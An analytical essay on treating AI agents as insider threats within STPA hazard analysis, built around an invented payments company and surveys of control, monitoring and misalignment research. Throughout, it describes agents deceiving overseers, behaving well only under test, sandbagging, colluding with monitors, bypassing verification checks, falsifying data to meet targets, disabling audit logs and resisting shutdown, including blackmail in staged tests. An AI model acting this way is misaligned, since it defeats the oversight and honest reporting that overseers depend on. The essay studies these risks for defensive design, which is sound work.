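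Only the storage scenario contains an intentional unsafe control action in the strict sense, because there the agent itself gives the unsafe command, but the analysis does not explain why it would do so. The false belief Mylius records is the designers' assumption that the agent would use the storage only for its tasks. The other causes are gaps in monitoring and in the rules on file access. An analyst can thus get practical results from treating the agent as a possible insider without a theory of its motives.

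The example is a demonstration on an imaginary company, based on a scenario from an earlier paper. Mylius did not compare it with an analysis that omitted the agent from the list of threats, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Analysts would plausibly not have thought of the persuaded auditor without first supposing that the agent had something to hide, but the paper cannot show this.

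### An insider threat with no outside adversary

Research on agent security has encountered the same gap as STPA-Sec. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes to have an effect. For each kind of attack, Chu records the adversary's position, such as outside the system or in its supply chain. The position is "None" for one entry, which Chu calls the agentic insider threat, in which an agent acts against human intentions because it acquired a wrong goal in training, without anyone having tampered with it.

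A learned controller with its own objective is compared to an employee who sincerely holds a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The employee appears loyal, passes security audits and does valuable work, and the difference in goals shows only in circumstances that no audit covered. This is a better model for a learned objective than a bribed spy, since nobody has recruited the controller and it need not wish to do harm.

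Chu also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat. This is true only by definition, because an agent must pass those evaluations to count as such a threat. The claim therefore doesn't show how well the evaluations work. A company needs to know what share of agents with unwanted objectives its evaluations would catch, and that has to be determined by experiment.

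Chu cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, a test might still detect behaviour that training fails to remove. Another argument is that the number of possible triggers is unlimited, so no set of tests can try them all. This is a good reason not to treat a clean result as proof of safety, but tests may still catch some misbehaviour.

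The survey's recommendations fit the weaker conclusion. For dormant triggers, Chu recommends adversarial training and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and developers can do both before deployment. The strong claim holds up better for drift, in which an agent's behaviour changes gradually in response to what it meets after deployment. Tests cannot find an objective the agent does not have yet. For drift, Chu recommends monitoring across many sessions. The payments company thus has reason to test the agent before giving it the Deploy Change command and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

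### How developers and governments use the comparison

Some companies that build these models now make the insider comparison themselves. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported staged tests in which models intentionally chose harmful actions that nobody had asked for, and concluded that models could "act similarly to an insider threat". In later case studies, Anthropic distinguished this from harmful compliance, in which the model does what a malicious user requests.

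In June 2026, Google DeepMind published an AI Control Roadmap for the agents it uses internally. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, explain that it "treats untrusted AI agents as potential 'insider threats'", much as a company would treat a possible rogue employee who already has access to the office. They also compare the arrangement to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can still brake. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the misalignment as an assumption "for security-planning purposes". DeepMind therefore plans for a misaligned agent without asserting that it has one, as supporters of the insider view recommend.

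The roadmap sorts what such an agent might do into loss of control, sabotage of its work, and direct harm such as destroying critical assets. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, reports that the roadmap proposes about 15 safeguards, ranging from ordinary activity logs to a trusted model that reads the agent's written reasoning.

DeepMind has also tried monitoring on about a million coding tasks. Shah and Flynn report that most of the flagged events did not come from adversarial intent. Many came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to achieve the user's goal. This is somewhat reassuring about current agents, though the count would not include an agent that evaded the monitor.

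Misunderstanding and overeagerness belong in different parts of an STPA analysis. An agent that misunderstands has an incorrect process model, which STPA already covers. An overeager agent may understand the situation correctly and act anyway, so its unsafe control action can be intentional without being hostile. Counting events without adversarial intent therefore does not show how many unsafe actions were unintentional.

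Government bodies recognise the same possibility but do not always call it an insider threat. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the new risks from models inside agent systems into three groups: attacks on models, deliberately placed backdoors, and the risk that "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat", for example because they pursue misaligned objectives. The third group describes the payments agent well, whereas the agent had no natural place among the threat sources in NIST's 2012 guide. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that basic security principles still apply but need adapting to agents.

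The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom use the term differently in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They write that "a malicious actor can exploit a compromised AI agent as an insider threat". The threat begins with an outsider who takes over the agent, as in conventional STPA-Sec. The agencies discuss goal misalignment and deception under separate headings. One of their examples is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

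In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed a reported case under misalignment. An AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. No attacker was involved. Under DeepMind's usage this agent could count as an insider threat, while the Australian guidance reserves that term for an agent somebody has compromised. Two organisations planning for "insider threats from AI" could therefore prepare for different events, with one that follows DeepMind's usage concentrating on the agent's own conduct and one that follows the Australian guidance concentrating on keeping attackers away from it.

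These documents show that treating a model as a possible insider has become a normal planning assumption. Their agreement is not evidence that any particular model has a harmful objective, and several of them include this caveat about their own assumptions.

### How far a model resembles a human insider

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. This fairly describes the possible damage, since a leaked file is equally public whoever leaked it. They add that models may pose the higher risk because existing insider programmes cover only people. But this gap shows only that nobody is managing the risk. Rohin Shah of DeepMind told Kahn that "AI is systematically different from humans", and the size of the risk depends on those differences, some of which raise it while others lower it.

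**Motive.** A security officer who worries about an employee can look for debts, a grievance or contact with a foreign intelligence service. A model has no salary or career. Martin and Mercer concluded from differences of this kind that a model was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its organisation was about to retire it. Two months later Anthropic published its staged tests. In one of them, according to Lawfare, a model used blackmail to try to stop a planned wipe. The mistake was to look for a human motive, because an agent whose objective is to finish its work may treat a shutdown as an obstacle without any resentment or fear of death. An analyst who finds that no human motive applies may therefore conclude too quickly that the agent has no reason to do harm.

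Employers vet people through records, references and interviews, and forming a reliable view of someone's character takes a long time. Martin and Mercer suggest that a well-resourced team might evaluate a language model in a day, because it can run many automated tests quickly. It can also put the model in the same situation a thousand times with small changes, which is impossible with a job applicant. DeepMind also proposes examining a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

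Models may also be easier to screen than people because of when their objectives form. Most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so pre-employment checks would have missed them. A model that acquired its objective in training already has it when testing begins. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation. A model can also change after passing its tests, through new data or edits to its instructions, and the updated version is in effect a new insider with the old version's access.

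Much of the security around employees works by deterrence, because they have something to lose. *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human insiders cannot keep probing a company's defences, because a company that catches them can dismiss them or have them arrested. A company can withdraw or retrain a model, but it is unclear that this deters anything. If the model's objective favours avoiding retraining, the prospect of retraining could even encourage concealment. If a safeguard works on people mainly through fear of punishment, an analyst therefore needs a new justification for relying on it with a model.

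Companies divide sensitive work among employees partly because a conspiracy is hard to organise. One commenter on the same post observes that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to cheat their client, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. Instances of one model are closer to sharing a brain, so when one instance approves another's code, the author and the reviewer may share a single objective. Mylius allows for this by treating the second copy of the agent as a monitor that might collude.

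Copying also changes what a company can do after an incident. Another commenter compares a hundred developers with a hundred agents that run on the same model. The company can dismiss one careless developer and lose 1 per cent of its developers, while any change to the model affects all the agents at once. Acting on a suspicion is therefore more disruptive, although a successful correction also reaches every copy.

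An agent can act much faster than a rogue employee and on a larger scale. Permissions based on job roles also fit agents badly. Four Flynn, DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that one agent may do the work of several roles and that it can be hard to tell whom it is working for. He favours permissions that change with the task, so an agent might read a database for one job and lose that access minutes later.

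People disagree about how much access agents need. The LessWrong post argues that agents which do a whole engineer's job will need an engineer's broad access, and that they will also be as numerous as a website's users. A company would then face the hard parts of defending against both insiders and outsiders. The post is tentative about this, and several commenters disagree. One estimates that a company could get 80 per cent of the benefit with 20 per cent of the access. Another notes that an employee would quit if every step of a repetitive job required a new permission, whereas an agent can request access to individual database rows all day. If these commenters are right, a company can restrict an agent much more tightly than a person, and comparing the agent to a human employee would lead the company to grant it too much access.

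Comparing the model to an insider is most misleading about where the objective comes from. An employer hires adults whose characters have already been formed by other people and events, and can do little more than select and supervise them. An AI developer produces the model's dispositions through its choice of training data and rewards, even if it does not fully understand the result. An unwanted objective is therefore partly a defect in the developer's own work. An analysis that only listed the model as an insider would draw attention away from the training process, which the developer controls and can change.

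If the payments company bought its model from a developer, it did not shape the objective and may know little about how the training went. Its position is then closer to that of an ordinary employer whose applicant has incomplete references. In its request for information, NIST asks what data and documentation a model's developer should pass on to companies further down the supply chain so that they can assess such threats. It would help the payments company to know how the developer tested the model for unwanted objectives, what the tests found, and what has changed in the model since.

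## The view that a model's goals belong in its overseer's process model

A third view focuses on the overseer's beliefs about the agent. It holds that an unwanted objective does harm mainly because the overseer does not know about it and so keeps giving the agent work and permissions it should not have. STPA already treats a controller's false beliefs as a leading cause of unsafe commands, so on this view the analyst needs no new kind of threat source. At the payments company, for example, the release engineer relies partly on beliefs about the agent when deciding which changes to approve, and the company checks those beliefs when it asks its supplier how the model behaved in testing.

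Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed analysis of this kind in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They wanted to give researchers, who mean many different things by "loss of control", a common way to describe it, and to give people who run AI systems a table of prompts for finding loss scenarios.

### A person in the controller's seat

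The analysis covers a single control loop during operation. The controller is a person or team, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service, and the AI is part of the controlled process. The staff can change the AI's instructions, replace it with another model, add safeguards or shut it down. They learn what the AI is doing from whatever the monitoring sends back.

Barrett and colleagues chose this arrangement because it is simple and fundamental. They do not argue that a model's goals belong only in the overseer's process model, so the general view goes further than they do.

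Barrett and colleagues think STPA suits the problem partly because it already deals with people, who, like an AI, are hard to inspect from outside and may deceive. Analysts have also applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of staff who are collectively far more capable than the executive. Barrett and colleagues accept that the comparison with people has limits, since an AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it can deceive.

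A belief about an agent's objective also fits the definition of a process model. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider a controller's beliefs about what the process can do, has done and will do next. A belief about the agent's objective is of the last kind, because it concerns what the agent will do.

### What the overseer gets wrong

The first of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios is outer misalignment, in which training rewards a different goal from the one the developer intended. Suppose the developer of the payments agent wants a dependable service but rewards fast transactions with few errors, because dependability is hard to measure. No test distinguishes the rewarded goal from the intended one, so the engineer assumes they are the same. The two goals conflict one busy afternoon, when the audit log is slowing the service down.

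Training can also go wrong when the reward is correct. In inner misalignment, the model learns to pursue a different goal that happens to lead to the intended behaviour in every test. A developer who rechecked only the reward would miss the problem.

In another scenario, a model recognises when someone is testing it, behaves well during the evaluation, and pursues its own goal later, when detection is less likely. The overseer believes that testing has verified the model's alignment, but it has shown only how the model behaves during evaluations.

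The overseer may also underestimate what the model can do. New abilities may have emerged since the evaluation, or the model may have deliberately underperformed on it, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases the company has designed its safeguards for a weaker system.

Barrett and colleagues add two scenarios in which the model need not have any unwanted goal. In one, the overseer overestimates the model and gives it work it cannot do. In the other, the model performs badly because conditions have changed since training. On this view, an analyst can therefore put incompetence and scheming in one category, which is useful when the analyst cannot yet tell which of them the company faces.

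Placing a model's goals in its overseer's process model is also useful because STPA has a procedure for working out what a process model needs. Leveson and Thomas start with a controller's responsibility, then identify the beliefs it needs and the feedback that would support them. For example, an aircraft's crew must switch off the automatic brake controller if it malfunctions. To do that, they must know it is malfunctioning, so the designers give them a fault indication.

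The release engineer is similarly responsible for revoking the agent's permission to deploy if its objective makes that permission dangerous. To do so, the engineer needs an accurate belief about the objective, but the agent provides no direct feedback about it. Barrett and colleagues thought that direct methods of examining a model, such as interpretability, were better suited to development than to operation. Google DeepMind's plan to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity would provide some of this feedback. Without it, the engineer has to infer the objective from behaviour. The procedure has at least narrowed a general worry about the agent's goals to a specific piece of missing feedback.

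### When the model does not carry out a command

Some loss scenarios start with a correct command that the controlled process fails to carry out. In the *STPA Handbook* the reasons are mostly physical, such as low hydraulic pressure in the brakes. Barrett and colleagues add four in which the AI does not comply because of its goals:

- It understands the system's purpose better than the controller does, and refuses a command that would make the system unsafe.
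- It pursues only some of the intended goals and ignores commands that serve the others.
- It has the intended goals but ranks them differently.
- It has different goals, and complies only when a command helps them or does not get in their way.

They also describe an AI that avoids a command by manipulating the authentication check, so that the real controller appears to be an impostor.

The refusal on safety grounds is a problem for the view that disobedience is a sign of a hostile model. Suppose the engineer orders the payments agent to restore an older version of the code, and the agent refuses because that version charges some customers twice. The engineer's false belief is about the code, and the agent's refusal protects the customers, much as a pilot may be right to refuse an instruction from air traffic control.

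To the engineer, though, this refusal may look just like one from an agent that wants to keep its own faster code. Barrett and colleagues point out that a controller who does not understand the refusal may force the command through and make matters worse. An engineer who always gave way would sometimes accept refusals that should be overridden. To choose well, the engineer needs to know the agent's reason and be able to check it.

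Overseers can also have true beliefs and still fail to act on them. Barrett and colleagues include an organisation that knows it should take an AI offline but depends on it too heavily to do so, and a person who cannot keep up with the system's speed. The payments engineer might know that the agent puts speed before logging, and keep it running because nobody else can maintain the service. The paper's list of causes is therefore wider than the claim that misalignment is mainly a matter of false beliefs.

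### From the hazard to the AI characteristic

Barrett and colleagues designed their table of causes to be read in two directions. People responsible for a particular system can start from a hazard and work back to its causes, while people who make rules for AI can start from a characteristic of the AI and see what it leads to. The table below shows one row, read back from the hazard, with an illustration from the payments company.

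| Column | Entry | At the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The system does not meet a safety constraint | The service processes payments without a working audit log |
| Control action | Continued operation of the AI, or the kill switch | The engineer can leave the agent running or stop it |
| Type of loss scenario | Unsafe control action | The engineer makes the wrong choice |
| Sub-type | Command not given, or given for the wrong duration | The engineer does not stop the agent |
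| Causal factor | Failure of the controller's process model | The engineer believes the agent will always preserve the log |
| Description | The AI's goals differ from those the designer intended and the controller assumed, and it complies only with commands that support or do not interfere with its goals | The agent's choices favour speed, even at the expense of the log |
| AI characteristics | Outer misalignment, agency, situational awareness | Training rewarded speed, and the agent acts on its own and understands its circumstances |

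The unsafe control action in this row is the engineer's. The agent's goal appears only in the description and the characteristics, as something the engineer has misjudged.

However, the description covers more than the causal factor does. Suppose the engineer learns the truth and gives the order to stop. The engineer's belief is now correct, but an agent that obeys only convenient commands may carry on. Carlucci and colleagues have a scenario type for part of this problem, in which a shutdown works only if the target cooperates, so an unresponsive process can delay it indefinitely. The agent's goal thus leads to two loss scenarios. In the first, the engineer does not give the command, and in the second, the command has no effect. Better information about the agent helps with the first but may not help with the second. Barrett and colleagues include the second among their reasons for non-compliance,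 but an analyst who relied only on this row's causal factor could miss it.

### An agent that watches for bomb threats

Barrett and colleagues tried out the table on an imaginary intelligence agency with access to the chat groups of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the conversations and flags any bomb threat to a human intelligence officer. The overseers sample both flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the flags with threats they hear about from other sources. They can upgrade the agent, change the terms it looks for or have its flags screened again. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

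The overseers' unsafe control actions include leaving an inadequate agent in service, withdrawing it too late, and putting it back because they wrongly believe it is safe. Some of the causes are ordinary mistakes, such as miscalculating the agent's error rate from samples or adding a keyword that disrupts its detection of other threats.

In other scenarios the agent's own judgement or goals play a part. In one, it stops flagging a term because the false alarms would overwhelm the officers, and the overseers, who do not know this, order it to resume flagging. In another, the agent learned in training to value privacy highly, so it does not flag conversations where a flag would identify the people involved.

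In the most troubling version, the agent has acquired a separate goal of learning as much as it can from the internet and other agents. It absorbs misinformation, decides that one group is harmless whatever its members write, and manipulates information so that sampling does not reveal the missing flags. Barrett and colleagues also describe an agent that knows the sampling method and follows its instructions only in conversations it expects the overseers to check.

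Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply, and many of its general rows fitted the case. This shows that the prompts can generate specific scenarios, but not that they generate more scenarios than another method would, because the team made no such comparison and invented the case.

### What the analysis leaves out

Barrett and colleagues leave out AI systems that act as automated controllers, AI that assists a human controller, malevolent people inside or outside the system, and interactions among several AI agents. They also do not address alignment, the problem of giving a model the right goals. They call the table preliminary and do not claim that any method, including STPA, will find every route to a loss of control.

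The omission of AI controllers matters a great deal in practice. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, an advanced model does the first round of monitoring and another automated stage filters out most of its alerts, so only tens of cases a week reach a person. Part of the overseer is therefore a learned controller too, and the company recognises a risk that the monitor will collude with the agent it is watching. A colluding monitor may have accurate beliefs about the agent. To treat collusion as a problem of false belief, the analyst has to look instead at what the people who trust the monitor believe about it.

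Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether the approach applies to AI systems far more capable than today's, and they say there can be no evidence on this yet. Such a system might be impossible to control, in which case no effective control structure could exist. They argue that trying to model one could still help designers "understand that the system they are considering building is uncontrollable", and so should not be built.

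This is a reasonable use of the method, although they also say that their framework is not meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. The analysis can still inform that decision. If the designers list what an overseer would have to know about the system's goals and can find no feedback that would provide it, they have a good reason to stop, though this does not prove that the system cannot be controlled.

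### Beliefs that the agent keeps false

The view's main difficulty is that a false belief can have different origins. Suppose the payments engineer believes that the agent always preserves the audit log. In one case, the belief is false because nobody tested the agent under heavy load. In another, the agent has learned which changes the engineer inspects closely and disables the log only in the others. The engineer's process model contains the same error in both cases. More tests would probably correct it in the first case, but the agent might pass them in the second, so the two cases need different remedies.

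An analyst using STPA must also explain what caused the false belief. Leveson and Thomas require the analyst to explain why feedback is poor in every scenario that involves it, because such feedback "cannot be prevented without understanding the reasons for it". They count correct but misleading sensor readings as poor feedback, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still moving. A model that behaves well only under test produces misleading information of a similar kind. But wheels do not lock in order to mislead the brake controller, and they would not adapt to a better sensor.

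Defenders of the view can reply that Barrett and colleagues do cover manipulation. They say an AI that wants to act independently may alter the information its overseer receives, and the intelligence agent does so in two of their scenarios. One row of the general table describes an AI that gives inaccurate information to sensors. They classify the cause as a flawed process model, as they do for many innocent errors, but list deception as the AI characteristic behind it. The difference is clear from the whole row, though an analyst who sorts the table by causal factor may miss it.

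Carlucci and colleagues also include a scenario type for actively misleading feedback, in which the source sends false or fabricated signals. They link it to three unsafe control actions, all failures by people to act: the engineer does not correct the agent, the engineer does not shut it down, and the oversight team does not shut it down. Their analysis thus treats deception by the agent as a reason for human inaction, as this view would.

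Manipulation is also plausible in the imagined company. The company does not tell its agents where the gaps in monitoring are, but the agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and might be able to work out from these what their overseers are likely to miss.

The reply shows that an analyst can record manipulation without moving the agent out of the controlled process. But it also partly supports the insider view, because to explain why the feedback is false, the analyst has to describe an agent that chooses its output for the effect on the overseer. The agent's goals then appear in the analysis directly, as well as through the overseer's mistaken beliefs about them.

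### One agent in two loops

The two views are easier to reconcile if the analyst draws more than one control loop. Barrett and colleagues themselves note that an AI can be both a controlled process and a controller, and that as a controller it may pursue its learned goals. Carlucci and colleagues' coding agent and the research agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* each have both roles.

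When the payments agent disables the audit log, it is both a controlled process and a controller. In the upper loop, the engineer is the controller. The engineer's unsafe control action is approving a change that disables the log while the service is processing payments, and the cause is a false belief about what the agent's changes tend to do. In the lower loop, the agent is the controller, and its unsafe control action is deploying the change. The agent does this intentionally, so the analyst has to look for the cause in how the agent selects its commands.

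These two descriptions are of the same event. The engineer in the upper loop has misjudged the agent's objective, which is part of the agent's control algorithm in the lower loop. Proponents of the overseer and insider views could therefore agree about everything that happened that afternoon and still write different entries.

An analyst studying the upper loop asks what the engineer would have to see to refuse the change, while one studying the lower loop asks about everything the agent can do with its permissions, including any small changes it may deploy without approval. The engineer can't have mistakenly approved those small changes, but may still have been wrong to leave the permission in place.

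Barrett and colleagues could omit the lower loop because the arrangement they chose has no AI controller, but the payments company must include it because its agent gives the Deploy Change command.

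## Whether intent changes the loss scenarios and the constraints

An analyst who draws the payments agent's own control loop has to explain why the agent chose the command that disabled the audit log. That explanation is worth the effort only if it changes what the company builds or does. The analyst can test this by taking one unsafe control action, explaining it with and without intent, and comparing the remedies.

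### Three explanations of one command

The entry is *the agent deploys a change that disables the audit log while the service is processing payments*. Leveson and Thomas warn against explaining such an entry with only a list of causes, because a list doesn't show how several causes combine. Each explanation therefore needs to be a short account of the events that lead to the command.

Suppose first that the agent is mistaken. The company retired one of its two copies of the log last spring, but the documentation still describes both. The agent receives a ticket to make the service faster and removes the logging code because it believes the other copy will keep recording.

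Alternatively, an outsider deceives the agent with a note planted in a customer's support message. The note says that the compliance team has approved a pause in logging. The agent reads it while working on a ticket and deploys the change, knowing that the log will stop but wrongly believing that the company wants this.

Finally, the agent may know all the relevant facts: there is only one log, payments are running, and nobody has approved a pause. But training rewarded the agent for closing tickets, and the log slows that work down, so the agent removes it. This is an intentional unsafe control action, even if the agent bears the company no ill will. The scenario is plausible, because in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), some models deleted audit flags when given performance targets that conflicted with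 rules.

| Scenario | Cause | Remedy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken agent | It believes a second log is still recording | Feedback that shows which logs are recording now | The feedback arrives late, or the agent misreads it |
| Deceived agent | It takes an outsider's text for an approval | Authentication, so that only signed approvals count | An outsider steals an engineer's credentials |
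| Knowing agent | Training rewarded closed tickets, and the log slows them | A check that the agent cannot alter, and a change in training | The agent finds a harmful change that the check does not recognise, or a way around the check |

If the company installs both the live log display and the signed approvals, the mistaken agent sees that only one log is left, and the deceived agent finds that the note has no signature. The knowing agent learns nothing that would change its choice, because it already knew both facts.

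Real cases may be harder to sort. In one test by Li and colleagues, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The agent decided that the laboratory results of another 25 were probably data entry errors and overwrote them. Its written reasoning reads like a false belief, but there was no evidence of any error, and the belief allowed the agent to meet the quota. An analyst who accepted this reasoning would recommend better feedback. It is more useful to ask whether accurate information would have changed the command, and here the agent already had the accurate results.

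### Moving the constraint out of the agent

The company needs a way to make the agent obey the constraint against deploying such a change. In braking software, a programmer writes the constraint into the code. The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is an instruction, which works only if the agent's control algorithm gives it enough weight. An instruction helps with the mistaken agent, which would comply if it had the facts, but not with the knowing agent, which has both the facts and the instruction and removes the log anyway. The company therefore has to assign the constraint to something the agent cannot alter.

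The company's audit-log check meets this condition. People who think the source of an unsafe action doesn't matter can fairly reply that the company might have built the same check for the mistaken agent alone. But it would then have had less reason to protect the check from the agent, which maintains the payments code. A company worried only about mistakes might sensibly let the agent maintain the check too.

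*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of the problem from Anthropic's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding agent. After a deploy command failed a preliminary check, the agent retried it with an option that skips verification. If an agent can use such an option, the check is not enforced.

The knowing agent therefore adds constraints on the company. The company must give the agent no permission to edit the check, its settings or the account that runs it, and must leave no bypass that the agent can use. The check must also establish that the log works. Li and colleagues deliberately gave some of their test environments a weaker check, which confirms that a safety log exists but not that its data are genuine. The payments company could avoid this weakness by sending a small test payment and looking for it in the log.

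Tetteh and colleagues divide the constraints for their hazard-analysis tool in a similar way. Of the principles they derived with STPA, 21 shape the language model's analysis and 8 govern the system around the model. A company that sorts its constraints this way can see which ones would still hold if the model stopped cooperating.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a general way to enforce constraints from outside the agent. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's clinic appointment, then reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. They use an adapted form of STPA to find such hazards and turn the resulting requirements into rules precise enough to check automatically. A program independent of the agent would intercept every tool call and check it against those rules before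 it runs.

The rules can block an action, require it, allow it without confirmation, or send it to a person to confirm. The payments company could block any deployment that stops the log, require a test payment after every deployment, allow changes to documentation, and ask the engineer to confirm any change to code the log depends on.

Doshi and colleagues have shown only that the design is consistent. They described the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed limit. The search quickly found leaks of private data when the rules were absent. Adding the rules eliminated the leaks within that limit and still let the agent reschedule meetings. But they left the program that would intercept real tool calls to future work, so they have proposed enforcement without demonstrating it in operation.

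The rules also depend on labels, such as one that marks an appointment as private. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. That assumption is less safe at the payments company, because the agent edits the company's code. If the agent could relabel the logging module as unrelated to the log, it would avoid the rule without changing it.

Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of enforcement outside the agent. A separate language model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user has not authorised. Anthropic lists four possible causes of a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, planted instructions, and a misaligned model with a goal of its own. It says that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action". The classifier's default rules forbid the agent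 to disable logging, deploy to production or change its own permissions.

OpenAI takes a similar approach with its GPT-6 Astra model, strengthening protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". Both developers' practice supports the view that one barrier can guard against several causes.

However, auto mode does not provide the kind of guarantee that Doshi and colleagues want. In Anthropic's first published tests, it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic had tuned it for overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had examples of these and was not seeing misaligned models in practice. The 17 per cent figure therefore does not show how well the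 classifier would stop an agent that was trying to evade it.

### What the agent's reports and test results are worth

The release engineer usually reads the agent's summary before approving a change. If the agent is mistaken, the summary helps the engineer catch the error. It might say that the second log will keep recording, and the engineer would remember that there is no second log. A deceived agent might cite the compliance team's approval, which the engineer could look up. A knowing agent could describe the change as a minor clean-up and not mention the log.

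Once the analyst allows that the agent may act knowingly, its reports no longer count as independent feedback. The engineer needs to get the log's status from a source the agent cannot write to. The engineer can still use the reports to decide where to look, and a warning from the agent is worth checking even if its reassurances deserve little weight. Warnings are not fully reliable either, since an agent could raise a false alarm to get a change it wants.

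Anthropic applied this reasoning to auto mode. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results mainly to keep planted instructions out. With both included, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions, and Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing was part of the reason. An agent's account of its own work can thus mislead a reviewer even when the agent means to help. The drawback of the restriction is that if the agent cancels a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

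Intent also makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. A mistaken agent will probably make the same mistake in a realistic copy of the payments service, so a test can expose it. A knowing agent may recognise the test and leave the log alone until it reaches the real service.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its agent would disable the log under pressure, and that an agent that would not do so always passes the test. If the test catches 90 per cent of the agents that would disable the log, a pass lowers the estimate to about 1 per cent. If it catches only 30 per cent because many of those agents recognise the test, a pass lowers the estimate to about 7 per cent.

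Evaluators already have trouble interpreting good behaviour from a model that may recognise it is being tested. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than an earlier OpenAI model did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A failed test would still be informative, because the company would have a clear reason to withhold access from an agent that disables the log when it may be under observation.

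### New ways for the overseer to go wrong

The release engineer can revoke the agent's permission to deploy. Allowing for a knowing agent adds situations in which the engineer could use this command unsafely:

- The engineer does not revoke the permission after the agent has tried to get around the log check.
- The engineer revokes it too late, after the agent has set up a scheduled job that can deploy changes without it.
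- The engineer revokes it while the agent is halfway through repairing the log.
- The engineer ends a suspension before anyone has found out what else the agent changed.

An analysis of a mistaken agent would include some of these, such as revoking the permission too late, but the deadline is different. The engineer usually has until a mistaken agent's next harmful change. A knowing agent can use the time after its first failed attempt to secure another route, so the engineer may have to revoke the permission much sooner after that attempt.

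The list also includes a harmful intervention, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* includes similar entries. The paper covers a team that fails to shut down an agent during a theft of code, but also one that shuts the agent down when no theft has occurred, or keeps it off for longer than the investigation requires. If an analyst adds only the failures to intervene, the company will intervene too readily.

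The loss, the hazard and the wording of the original unsafe control action are the same whichever explanation is true, and so are most of the agent's other unsafe control actions. The analyst may add a few that are hard to imagine without intent, such as the agent hiding information in files to preserve it through a memory reset. But most of the new work is in the loss scenarios and the constraints that follow from them.

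### Random errors and chosen ones

Companies often combine safeguards, hoping one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how the harmful changes arise, as another set of invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose the payments company has both its automated tests and its human reviewer check the same 1,000 harmful changes. The tests miss 50 and the reviewer misses 40. If the misses are independent, the reviewer misses 4 per cent of the 50 changes the tests missed, so about 2 in 1,000 random errors pass both safeguards.

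A controller that knows which two changes pass both safeguards can choose one of them every time. The safeguards are as good as before, but their combined success rate of 99.8 per cent applies only to changes drawn at random. Even rare choices of this kind can matter, because with these numbers two chosen changes would do as much harm as 1,000 random errors.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, set out the mathematics for pairs of systems that detect intruders, and it applies equally to tests and reviewers. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that safeguard A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be its average over all the attacks that arrive. Define θ_B(x) and Q_B in the same way for safeguard B. If the two safeguards fail independently on any given attack, then

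P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when attacks that tend to get past one safeguard also tend to get past the other. In the invented example it is zero, so the result is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. If the reviewer relied on the test results, all 40 of the reviewer's misses might be among the tests' 50. Even a random error would then pass both safeguards 40 times in 1,000, rather than 2. Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct", so a company should not multiply two miss rates without evidence that the misses are independent.

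The averages also depend on how often each attack occurs, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control this. An attacker who knows the safeguards perfectly will use only the attack with the largest value of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), so the result depends on that attack rather than on the average miss rates.

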